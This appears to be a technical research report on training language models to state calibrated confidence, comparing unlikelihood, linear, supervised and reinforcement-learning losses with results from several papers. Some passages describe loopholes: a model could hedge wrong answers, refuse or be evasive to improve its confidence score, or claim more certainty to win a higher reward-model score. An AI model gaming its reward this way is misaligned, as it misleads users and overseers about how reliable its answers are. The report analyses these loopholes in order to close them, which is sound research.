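| Level | Weight if right | Weight if wrong | Average weight | Optimum, unlikelihood loss | Optimum, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
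| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1 |

For the unlikelihood loss, we minimise the sum of −(average weight) × log(1 − p) over the levels. Adding a little probability to a level raises this loss at the rate (average weight)/(1 − p). At the optimum, every level in use must have the same rate, or the model could gain by moving probability from one to another:

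0.25 / (1 − p(50%)) = 0.17 / (1 − p(90%))

The two probabilities add up to 1, so p(90%) = 0.25/0.42 = 0.60 and p(50%) = 0.17/0.42 = 0.40. At these values, adding probability to either level raises the loss at the same rate, 0.42. Adding even a little probability to 10% would raise it at a rate of 0.65, so the optimal probability there is 0.

A linear loss is the sum of each confidence level's probability times its weight. Moving probability from the 50% level to the 90% level therefore lowers the loss by 0.08 per unit, however much has already moved, so all the probability ends up on 90%.

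In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train stated confidence with this linear loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, and prove that its optimum is the level closest to q. Reinforcement learning has the same property because average reward is also linear in the probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that training for right answers drives a model to put all its probability on one response. Their proof shows that such an optimum exists but doesn't rule out others, since two equally good responses could share the probability.

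The same pattern holds with two wordings. The expected share of mismatches is (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), which is linear in p and lowest at p = 1 whenever q is above 0.5. Training on the plain count of mismatches would therefore build greedy decoding's choice into the weights, so sampling would give the same text as greedy decoding.

Under greedy decoding, the two losses lead to the same stated confidence, because the unlikelihood loss also gives the most probability to the level closest to q. Under sampling, a model at the unlikelihood optimum says "50%" in four out of ten answers where it should say "90%". Its expected Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.17 for always saying "90%".

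Much of this spread comes from the randomness of single outcomes, which adds q(1 − q) = 0.16 to every average weight and makes the levels look more alike than they are. Ma and colleagues reduce this randomness by having the model answer each question several times and including the share of correct answers in the target. If the weights used only the share correct out of eight answers, the added 0.16 would shrink to 0.02, and the optimum would put 0.79 on 90% and 0.21 on 50%.

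However, that share describes the question as a whole, and some answers to it may be more likely to be right than others. Fan and colleagues derive how much this matters for their own target, which mixes the outcome of the individual answer with the share. With an even mix and eight answers per question, the best-fitting confidence is 72.5% for an answer that has a 90% chance of being right on a question the model gets right half the time.

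The gaps also have to be squared, because absolute gaps reward overconfidence here just as they do when a model states a single probability.

When confidence is expressed in words, someone also has to assign each phrase a probability before grading its penalty. Language models are a convenient source of these numbers, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that they rate expressions of probability higher than people do. If a model rated "probably" at 80% and readers took it to mean 70%, a model trained on that rating would learn to say "probably" for answers that are right 80% of the time, and readers would trust those answers too little.

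### Separating the tone from the answer

Real replies don't begin with HI or LO. Asked which newspaper Peter Parker worked for, BlenderBot replied, "I think it was the Daily Bugle, but I'm not sure." The answer is correct but expresses doubt, so the loss should discourage the doubt. Because the doubt appears at both ends of the sentence, a penalty on the opening alone would leave "but I'm not sure" in place.

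Confident errors are harder to target because confidence is mostly the absence of recognisable markers of doubt. Mielke and colleagues looked for phrases in BlenderBot's answers that predicted whether people would judge them confident. "I'm not" was by far the strongest sign of doubt, with a weight of −4.1 in their statistical model. The strongest sign of confidence was an answer that began with "It", with a weight of only 0.8. To discourage a confident error, the loss would often have to penalise an ordinary word like "It" because the sentence should have started with a hedge.

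Penalising the whole reply, as Li, Roller and colleagues did for contradictions, avoids this search but also makes a correct answer less likely when the model hedges it. Training could even reward the model for replacing "Daily Bugle" with a wrong newspaper, because a hedged wrong answer is not a mismatch. A model that always hedged and was always wrong would have no mismatches.

Researchers who train confidence by reinforcement learning must guard against the same loophole. *CALIBER* (2026) keeps a separate reward for accuracy because wrong answers with low confidence can earn a high calibration reward. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a related risk, that a model may improve its confidence score by refusing to answer or being evasive. The paper's method applies the training signal for confidence only to the confidence tokens and the signal for accuracy only to the answer tokens.

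Ma and colleagues separate the signals in the same way. When they removed the separation, accuracy on five sets of maths problems fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and expected calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. An unlikelihood loss could also keep the signals separate by choosing its negative candidates only from the words that express confidence.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy also raise confidence, because right answers tend to come with higher confidence, and that this works against calibration. But when they calculate how to improve calibration, they treat the model's accuracy as fixed, even though raising it also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. With squared error, including this effect removes the conflict they derive.

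Separate training signals for the hedge and the answer don't fully protect the answer if the hedge comes first, because the model conditions its answer on the hedge. When Mielke and colleagues changed only the confidence token, BlenderBot often changed its answer. If the model states its confidence after the answer, that statement can't affect the answer it follows. Training on the confidence tokens can still change answers in later replies, because the same weights produce both.

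### Wordings that nobody listed

The result p = q depends on HI and LO being the only options. Suppose the model can also open with "People say that…", which nobody has labelled as confident or doubtful. If it always uses that opening, the penalties on HI and LO both fall to zero. Penalising mismatches in both directions therefore keeps the model from always expressing doubt, but doesn't keep it from switching to unlabelled wordings.

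Good examples close this gap if the penalty isn't too strong. Suppose likelihood training raises HI after right answers and LO after wrong ones, and the unlikelihood loss penalises the mismatch with weight α. As long as α is at most 1, the best solution is still p = q, with nothing on the unlisted opening. Above 1, some probability escapes. The balance for HI is then

q / p(HI) = α(1 − q) / (1 − p(HI))

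and the one for LO is the same with q and 1 − q exchanged. With α = 3 and q = 0.8, HI gets 0.57, LO gets 0.08, and the unlisted opening gets the remaining 0.35. This limit applies to the penalty's total strength, so a large α with small candidate weights could still be safe.

Another option is to calculate the loss from the probabilities of the listed tokens relative to one another, as both Fan and colleagues and Li, Wu and colleagues do. These relative probabilities always add up to 1, so the model can't lower the loss by making other words more likely. But the loss no longer discourages those words either. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it sometimes left out the confidence score or repeated itself, so they added a likelihood term for that model.

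### Lopsided data

BlenderBot would have been a difficult first test because about a quarter of its answers were confident and wrong, while only about 1% were doubtful and right. A loss applied only to the mismatches it produced would therefore train it almost exclusively to express less confidence.

Even if the loss penalized mismatched wording after every answer, BlenderBot would rarely learn to sound confident, because its accuracy is low. The calibrator gave only 28 of nearly 4,800 test answers more than a 50% chance of being right. If BlenderBot learned exactly these estimates, it would sound confident on only those 28 questions under greedy decoding. If confident errors were weighted three times as heavily, it would sound confident only in its answer that the pancreas produces insulin.

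A common response to lopsided data is to give both classes the same total weight. Here, right answers are 4.8% of all answers, so each would count about twenty times as much as a wrong one. This is equivalent to setting w to about 0.05, which lowers the greedy threshold to 4.8%. The chatbot would then sound confident whenever an answer was more likely to be right than its average answer, which would bring back much of the overconfidence that the training was supposed to remove.

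A more accurate model would be a better subject, as long as it still made enough mistakes to learn from. The method needs many answers on both sides of the threshold and some signal inside the model of which side each answer is on.

### When the penalty adds something to good examples

When there are two wordings and every answer has a good example, the unlikelihood loss only makes the updates larger. Good examples are also easy to get, for instance by using the control tokens from the BlenderBot experiment to rewrite confident wrong answers as doubtful ones.

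The penalty is more useful when several hedges would be acceptable. Training on a good example that begins "I'm not sure" makes that phrase more likely and "I think" and "possibly" less likely, so the model may learn a stock opening. Penalizing "Obviously" doesn't specify which hedge should replace it, although it can also make "Of course" more likely, which is overconfident too.

The case for the unlikelihood loss is strongest when confidence has several levels. Training on good examples requires someone to label each answer with the correct level, which a single outcome can't determine, whereas graded penalties require only knowing whether the answer was right. The linear loss shares this advantage, and it concentrates probability on the right level, while the unlikelihood loss spreads it across levels. But the linear loss provides only a weak correction when the model already strongly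 favors the wrong level.

Suppose a model answers incorrectly after giving the confidence level "99%" a probability of 0.99 and "50%" a probability of 0.01. With squared-gap weights, the linear loss pushes the logit of "99%" by only −0.007, because it weights comparisons between levels by the probabilities the model already gives them. The graded unlikelihood loss pushes that logit by −0.97, which is over a hundred times as much.

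Fan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence levels cluster on a few values even before reinforcement learning, and that training for calibration didn't spread them out. So an unlikelihood loss might work best on short factual questions that a program can check, in a model that states its confidence after the answer, chooses from a fixed list of levels, and decodes greedily. There it could be faster than a linear loss at breaking a habit of saying "99%", and still lead the model to the level closest to the truth. It would probably be much less than a hundred times faster, since common training algorithms rescale small updates.

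## Experiments that train confidence by supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to express calibrated confidence, at least on short questions like those in the training data. The calibration carries over only partly to other subjects and other ways of asking. No experiment of this kind has used an unlikelihood loss on mismatched responses, but several test the proposal's assumption that a model can learn to state how likely its answers are to be right without a separate calibrator at inference time.

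The main difficulty is choosing a target confidence, because knowing whether a single answer is correct doesn't determine how confident the model should have been. Researchers have based targets on the model's accuracy on similar questions or on its own judgement of its answers. Some have instead designed losses that only require knowing whether each answer is correct.

### Accuracy on similar questions

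Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each arithmetic answer. They divided addition, subtraction and similar problems into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and its accuracy on the sub-task became the target confidence for all 100. If it got 44% of a sub-task right, it was trained to write "Confidence: 44%" after every answer in that sub-task, including the right ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some poor targets. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

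They then tested the model on kinds of question it had not been trained on. The questions in one set had several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", and GPT-3 answered these much more accurately than the training questions (a median accuracy of 65% against 21%). The other set contained multiplication, division and related problems. In the table, calibration error is a version of ECE with groups of equal size. The constant is the single confidence that scored best on the training questions.

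| Source of confidence | Several answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

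On questions with several answers, the stated percentages were clearly the best of the four, although they were too low because the training questions were harder. On multiplication and division, they were no better than a constant confidence, and GPT-3's untrained token probabilities had a much better Brier score. Another comparison in the paper gives Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127 for what appears to be the same trained model on the same two sets, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

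GPT-3 may have needed little new knowledge to express calibrated confidence. With 50 solved examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, it was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The wording of the confidence levels hardly mattered. When five verbal levels replaced percentages in training, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the model could evidently learn what each label meant from the examples alone.

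### The model's own judgement

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, gave each answer its own target and trained hedged wording. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, and built the training data as follows:

1. The model answers each trivia question four times by sampling.
2. The same model reads each answer and judges whether it is true. The probability of "true", relative to "false", is the raw confidence.
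3. A correction fitted to one or two thousand labelled questions turns the raw confidence into a calibrated probability.
4. A table based on a survey of how people understand such phrases converts the probability into words, such as "highly unlikely".
5. The researchers add the phrase before, after or within the answer, and fine-tune the model on the result.

The fine-tuned models' phrases matched their accuracy well on new questions from the same two collections, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. This held for both model sizes, with or without earlier post-training. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, which makes sense because the model can then take the answer into account. Chaudhry and colleagues scored the phrases by converting them back into probabilities with the same table. The results therefore show that the models used the phrases consistently with the table, but not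 how readers would interpret them in a real conversation.

They did not fine-tune on TruthfulQA, a third collection with questions about popular misconceptions, because Gemini's judgements of its own answers to them were poorly calibrated even after the correction. Training on a model's own judgement can't help much where that judgement is bad. Unlikelihood labels would avoid this problem because they would come from checked answers, but the model would still need some internal sign that it was repeating a misconception.

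A later experiment took its targets from agreement between answers and tested more carefully how far the training carries over. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each training question and measured the share that agreed with the most common one. They set the target confidence to the model's accuracy on training questions with that level of agreement, plus a little random noise. If eight of the ten answers agree, and the model is right on 60% of the training questions with that much agreement, the target is 60% before the noise is added. After training, the model needs only one answer to state its confidence.

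The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini after training on three collections together.

| Test questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), in training | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K), in training | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), in training | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA), new | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
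| Medicine (MetaMedQA), new | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Law (LegalBench), new | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

All the test questions were new, but those in the first three rows come from collections also used in training. The improvement on these rows was very large. It didn't come from better answers, since models trained on a single collection changed in accuracy by only about one percentage point across the tests. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed broadly the same pattern.

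On new datasets, the gains were much smaller, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. AUROC still rose on all three, so the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, even where the percentages were inaccurate.

One of their further tests suggests why. They trained the model on the raw agreement between answers, without converting it into accuracy. AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the three training collections was 0.31, 0.40 and 0.25 instead of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. So the model's consistency determined how the confidences were ranked, and its accuracy on the training questions determined how high they were. A level fitted to trivia, maths and academic subjects can easily be wrong for questions about misconceptions. I would expect unlikelihood training, if it works, to have the same weakness, because its penalties would also reflect how often the model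 was right on the training questions.

The random noise made no measurable difference to ECE or AUROC, but the model used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA with the noise and only 12 without it.

### A loss that needs only right or wrong

Li, Wu and colleagues developed ConfTuner, which uses a linear loss called the tokenized Brier score. Computing this loss requires only knowing whether each answer is correct, so the method doesn't need to group questions or sample repeatedly. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions from HotpotQA, with one answer to each. Training took four minutes on four GPUs.

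The averages in the table are calculated from their results. The four other datasets are GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, four other collections | AUROC, all five | Accuracy, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
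| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Calibration improved in all three models, and the improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. ConfTuner reduced Llama's average ECE over the five collections from 0.28 to 0.11, while two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE, reduced it only to 0.25 and 0.24. LACIE also halved Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA.

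For Qwen and Ministral, the training loss applied only to the tokens that express confidence, yet accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 3 and 6 percentage points, respectively. Restricting the loss to these tokens therefore didn't fully preserve accuracy, and an unlikelihood loss on them would carry the same risk.

Qwen's result on HotpotQA is surprising, because the loss is lowest when a model states the confidence level closest to its chance of being right. After training, Qwen answered 29% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.42 implies that its average confidence was still about 71%, down from about 92%. The proof doesn't show that training reaches the lowest loss, and training may stop well short of it.

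One possible cause is that a linear loss corrects a model only weakly when it already strongly favours the wrong level. If so, a graded unlikelihood loss might have corrected Qwen faster. But Ministral started with an average confidence of about 99% and ended up much better calibrated, with a learning rate three times as high as Qwen's. The difference could just as well come from settings like the learning rate. Repeating the experiment with a graded unlikelihood loss would take little compute and would directly test the advantage expected from the arithmetic.

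Training too long could also be a problem. Each training answer has one fixed outcome, so the model can minimise its training loss by memorising the outcomes and stating 0% or 100%. It learns to say "70%" only while it can't tell the training questions apart well enough to memorise their outcomes. The same is true of the unlikelihood loss.

Li, Wu and colleagues also compared ConfTuner, which trains calibration into the model's weights, with a separate classifier that read Llama's final hidden state and left the model unchanged. The better of two versions of the classifier had an average ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.11 and 0.67 for ConfTuner. ConfTuner did slightly better, but most of the useful information was already in the hidden state.

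Training on percentages partly carried over to confidence expressed in words. When Llama was asked to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, its average AUROC was 0.57 before training and 0.65 after. When the prompt asked it to express its uncertainty, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. Average ECE calculated from these percentages fell from 0.19 to 0.15, though it rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on StrategyQA. Training on numbers seems a reasonable place to start even if the aim is better-calibrated wording, but the wording needs to be tested separately.

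### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of questions

A model could become well calibrated by learning which kinds of question it gets wrong, without being able to tell whether a particular answer is right. The calibrator that read only BlenderBot's questions worked this way. Lin and colleagues' training could easily teach this too, because every question in a sub-task has the same target confidence.

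Lin and colleagues tested this possibility with a simple statistical model that predicted confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's Brier score was clearly better on multiplication and division, at 0.127 against 0.177, but the scores were nearly equal on questions with several answers, at 0.290 and 0.297. The simple model was also a weak baseline, because it was trained on addition and subtraction and so could not learn how much harder multiplication is. The test rules out some crude rules of thumb, but a large language model could have learned much better ones.

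In the ConfTuner experiments, Llama's average ECE after training was 0.18 when it had to state its confidence before answering and 0.11 when it answered first. Its AUROC was 0.64 and 0.67, respectively. These results suggest that most of what Llama learned to report was available from the question, although having its answer in context helped.

Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers by GPT-4o, whose internal states it can't access. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A second model can thus judge a model's reliability better than the model itself does, which is useful for anyone who can't retrain the model. But GPT-4o had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show that it lacks self-knowledge. Llama's AUROC was somewhat higher on its own answers (0.67), as one would expect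 if it could use some information from its internal states, although GPT-4o's mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

Training on a different subject is a harder test. When Llama was trained on grade-school maths instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.48 to 0.23, but its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.66. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.10 and AUROC stayed at 0.60. On these factual questions, Llama's confidence was lower but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That separation did improve on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, where AUROC rose.

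The gains that Steyvers and colleagues found in medicine and law are better evidence for self-knowledge, because learning which trivia and maths topics are hard would help a model little there. The medical questions weren't entirely unfamiliar, though, since the academic training questions also covered health.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, before answering both. If training it to state percentages had given the model better access to a general sense of its own reliability, these choices should have improved too. On average, they didn't improve at all, and training on the choices didn't improve the percentages. The researchers conclude that the model learned two separate skills. The skills may have failed to transfer partly because the model had to choose before it had any answers to judge.

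Training on both tasks together worked better. On the three new collections, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE for single questions was 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15, compared with 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20 after training on percentages alone. Its choices between questions also improved. Joint training also improved Llama's percentages, but made its choices slightly worse than training on choices alone did.

These results seem to reflect both self-knowledge and knowledge of which questions are hard, and the second probably explains much of them. The AUROCs mostly compare answers to different questions, so they can't cleanly separate the two. A better test would sample right and wrong answers to the same question and check whether the model is more confident in the right ones, because knowing that the question is hard wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

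### Losses aimed at wrong tokens

Two further methods change the loss on individual tokens in ways that resemble unlikelihood training. One, by Cohen and colleagues, adds an "I don't know" token. To check that their loss was responsible for the result, they also trained Mistral-7B on the same text with the ordinary loss, and its accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA hardly changed.

They also compared the new token with a simple inference-time control, which withheld an answer if the probability of its first token was below a cut-off. On PopQA, both methods kept about 20 right answers per hundred questions, but the cut-off let through 11 wrong ones and the trained model only 6. On TriviaQA, the cut-off let through slightly fewer wrong answers than the trained model (17 against 20) but kept far fewer right ones (41 against 52). In this case, training the model to decide when to answer worked better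 than the cut-off, but only slightly better than sampling several answers, which takes more compute.

The training may also have affected the model's ordinary wording. Of 200 sampled outputs from the trained Mistral model that didn't contain the right answer, 16% used words such as "unknown" or "mystery" to avoid answering. Cohen and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so the rate may not have changed.

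Training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. An unlikelihood loss would avoid this failure because it is close to zero for such an improbable token, but it would do little to teach a model to use a hedge it never produces.

The other method, from *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, tries to spread out the model's probabilities where its top prediction is wrong and concentrate them where it is right. It uses entropy, H, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The function tanh squeezes H into the range from 0 to 1. If p is the probability of the top prediction, the loss at one position is

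−p × log(tanh H) if the top prediction is wrong

−(1 − p) × log(1 − tanh H) if it is right

The full loss averages each kind of position separately and adds the two averages. If the model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens, the loss is 1.04 when its top prediction is wrong and 0.04 when it is right. If it gives each token 0.5, the loss is 0.26 when the prediction is wrong and 0.46 when it is right. Training therefore discourages high confidence in wrong predictions and low confidence in right ones, but only in the token probabilities.

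Like the unlikelihood term, this loss lowers the probability of a wrong prediction without training the model toward a particular replacement. The correct token is used only to check whether the prediction was right. Accuracy still did not fall in the main tests, which used Meta's Llama-2 models. Each model was trained on a fifth of a dataset's questions and tested on the rest. The datasets included CoQA, whose questions are about a passage in the prompt, and TriviaQA, whose questions must be answered from memory.

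| Training | CoQA, 7B: ECE (accuracy) | TriviaQA, 7B | CoQA, 13B | TriviaQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 (83.5%) | 0.230 (70.5%) | 0.056 (85.5%) | 0.213 (76.1%) |
| Likelihood | 0.034 (92.5%) | 0.241 (65.3%) | 0.032 (94.1%) | 0.224 (69.7%) |
| Unlikelihood | 0.059 (89.5%) | 0.311 (65.9%) | 0.060 (92.5%) | 0.152 (73.1%) |
| Entropy-based loss | 0.009 (92.6%) | 0.209 (71.1%) | 0.008 (94.6%) | 0.137 (77.1%) |

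The entropy-based loss gave the lowest ECE in every case, though on TriviaQA it was still large. Another table in the paper gives the 7B model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 67.5% instead of 71.1%, which would be lower than without training. The benefit partly carried over to a different dataset. After training on CoQA with this loss, the AUROC of the model's token probabilities on TriviaQA was 0.83, compared with 0.78 after likelihood training.

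The table also contains a rare measurement of calibration after training with the unlikelihood loss itself. ECE was higher (worse) than with likelihood training in three of four cases and lower in the other. These results may not show how penalising wrong answers affects calibration, because the paper doesn't say which tokens it penalised. It says only that it implemented the loss as Welleck and colleagues described it, and their standard choice was to penalise words that had already appeared in the text, whether or not an answer was right.

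Penalising repeated words could do harm on CoQA, because the right answer often repeats words from the passage. This would fit the accuracy there, which was two to three percentage points lower than with likelihood training. The comparison suggests that an unlikelihood loss won't improve calibration just by discouraging repetition. It doesn't test what would happen if the loss penalised confident wording in wrong answers and doubtful wording in right ones.

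## Experiments that train confidence by reinforcement learning and preferences

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence accurately. In the best experiments, it reduced calibration error by a factor of ten or more with little or no loss of accuracy. The method suits the problem because the reward can be calculated after the model has finished its answer and a program has checked it. But the reward has to depend on confidence, because rewarding only right answers, or answers that people like, leaves models overconfident and sometimes makes them more so.

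### A penalty compared with the unlikelihood loss

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a reward or penalty, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. A penalty on an undesired output is closely related to the unlikelihood loss. The comparison below was calculated for this report and is not a published result.

Suppose the model makes a single choice and loses 1 point whenever it outputs c. Its average penalty is p(c), the probability of c, so reinforcement learning on average follows the gradient of p(c) with respect to the logits. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p(c)), points in the same direction but is 1/(1 − p(c)) times as large.

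| Probability of c | Average push on c from a penalty of 1 | Push on c from unlikelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 | 100 |

Reinforcement learning barely corrects a model that almost always outputs c, because it learns by comparing outputs and the model rarely produces a different one. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, draws several replies to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a model opens with "Obviously" 99% of the time, about nine in ten groups of ten replies contain no other opening to compare it with. Standard GRPO also divides this difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. In large groups, this strengthens the push at p = 0.99 to about −0.10, which is still only a tenth of the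 push from the unlikelihood loss.

The two methods also have different optima. The average penalty counts mismatches, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards using confident wording either always or never, while the unlikelihood loss matches the probability of confident wording to accuracy.

### Overconfidence after ordinary post-training

Many chatbots learn from human feedback through a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by claiming more certainty, without improving its answers.

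Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with this reward on multi-step questions from HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy stayed at about 54% but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

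Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, we can estimate its average stated confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy. On both sets of questions, the estimate is about 93% before training and 100% afterwards. The fall in ECE on HotpotQA therefore came entirely from better answers. The model's AUROC after training was 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

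The same training had less effect on other models. On unfamiliar questions, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also used different prompts to ask for confidence before and after training, which may account for some of the change in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that rewarding correctness doesn't fix overconfident statements, but they are weaker evidence that it generally makes them worse.

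### The same data under three kinds of training

Token probabilities, which readers do not see, need separate evidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For questions with fixed options, the researchers measured the probability of the chosen option. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

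| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results show only that more reinforcement learning did not repair the model's calibration. They are not evidence that it made a well-calibrated model worse.

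The trivia results show how the objectives differ. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows the five middle groups, where confidence changes most.

| Group | Before: accuracy / confidence | Supervised: accuracy / confidence | GRPO: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% / 23% | 15% / 23% | 17% / 0% |
| 4 | 34% / 98% | 23% / 31% | 30% / 0% |
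| 5 | 45% / 100% | 44% / 46% | 44% / 1% |
| 6 | 59% / 100% | 64% / 64% | 67% / 96% |
| 7 | 74% / 100% | 81% / 78% | 79% / 100% |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost zero to almost 100% as accuracy passes 50%. Xie and colleagues point out this threshold but do not derive it. It follows from the reward, which was 1 point for a correct "Yes" or "No" and nothing for an incorrect one. The model earns the highest average reward by always choosing whichever is more likely to be correct. Supervised training instead minimises −log p for the correct label, and the average loss is lowest when the probability of "Yes" equals the chance that the answer is right.

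This is also good indirect evidence about unlikelihood, which is equivalent to likelihood training when there are only two options. An unlikelihood loss on these labels should therefore produce results close to the supervised ones. But the graded confidence is in the probability of "Yes", so under greedy decoding a reader would still see only "Yes" or "No".

### A logarithmic reward for stated numbers

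Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained models to state a whole number from 0 to 10 after each answer, which stands for a probability from 0% to 100%. If p is that probability, the reward before rescaling is

log p if the answer is right

log(1 − p) if it is wrong

This is the logarithmic score, so the model earns the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 8 earns −0.50 on average, while 9 earns −0.54 and 6 earns −0.59. The researchers set the two extremes slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

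Here, p is the confidence the model states, so a reader can see it in a single reply, unlike the probability that an unlikelihood loss trains on two wordings.

In training, the model first answers a question. The answer then becomes part of the input, and the reward changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens that follow, so the model can't improve its score by answering differently.

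The researchers trained five models on TriviaQA. They also trained a separate probe on each model's internal states, much like the calibrator for BlenderBot.

| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Separate probe: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.02, 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 66.6% → 65.0% | 0.02, 0.85 |
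| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 41.9% → 41.9% | 0.02, 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 52.4% → 52.8% | 0.10, 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 66.9% → 68.3% | 0.03, 0.87 |

These are large improvements, with almost no loss of accuracy. The probe had lower ECE for every model, while the trained model had higher AUROC for all but Gemma. The comparison is rough because the probes were evaluated on less accurate sets of answers. For Qwen-2.5-3B, 25% of those answers were right, compared with 42% of the trained model's.

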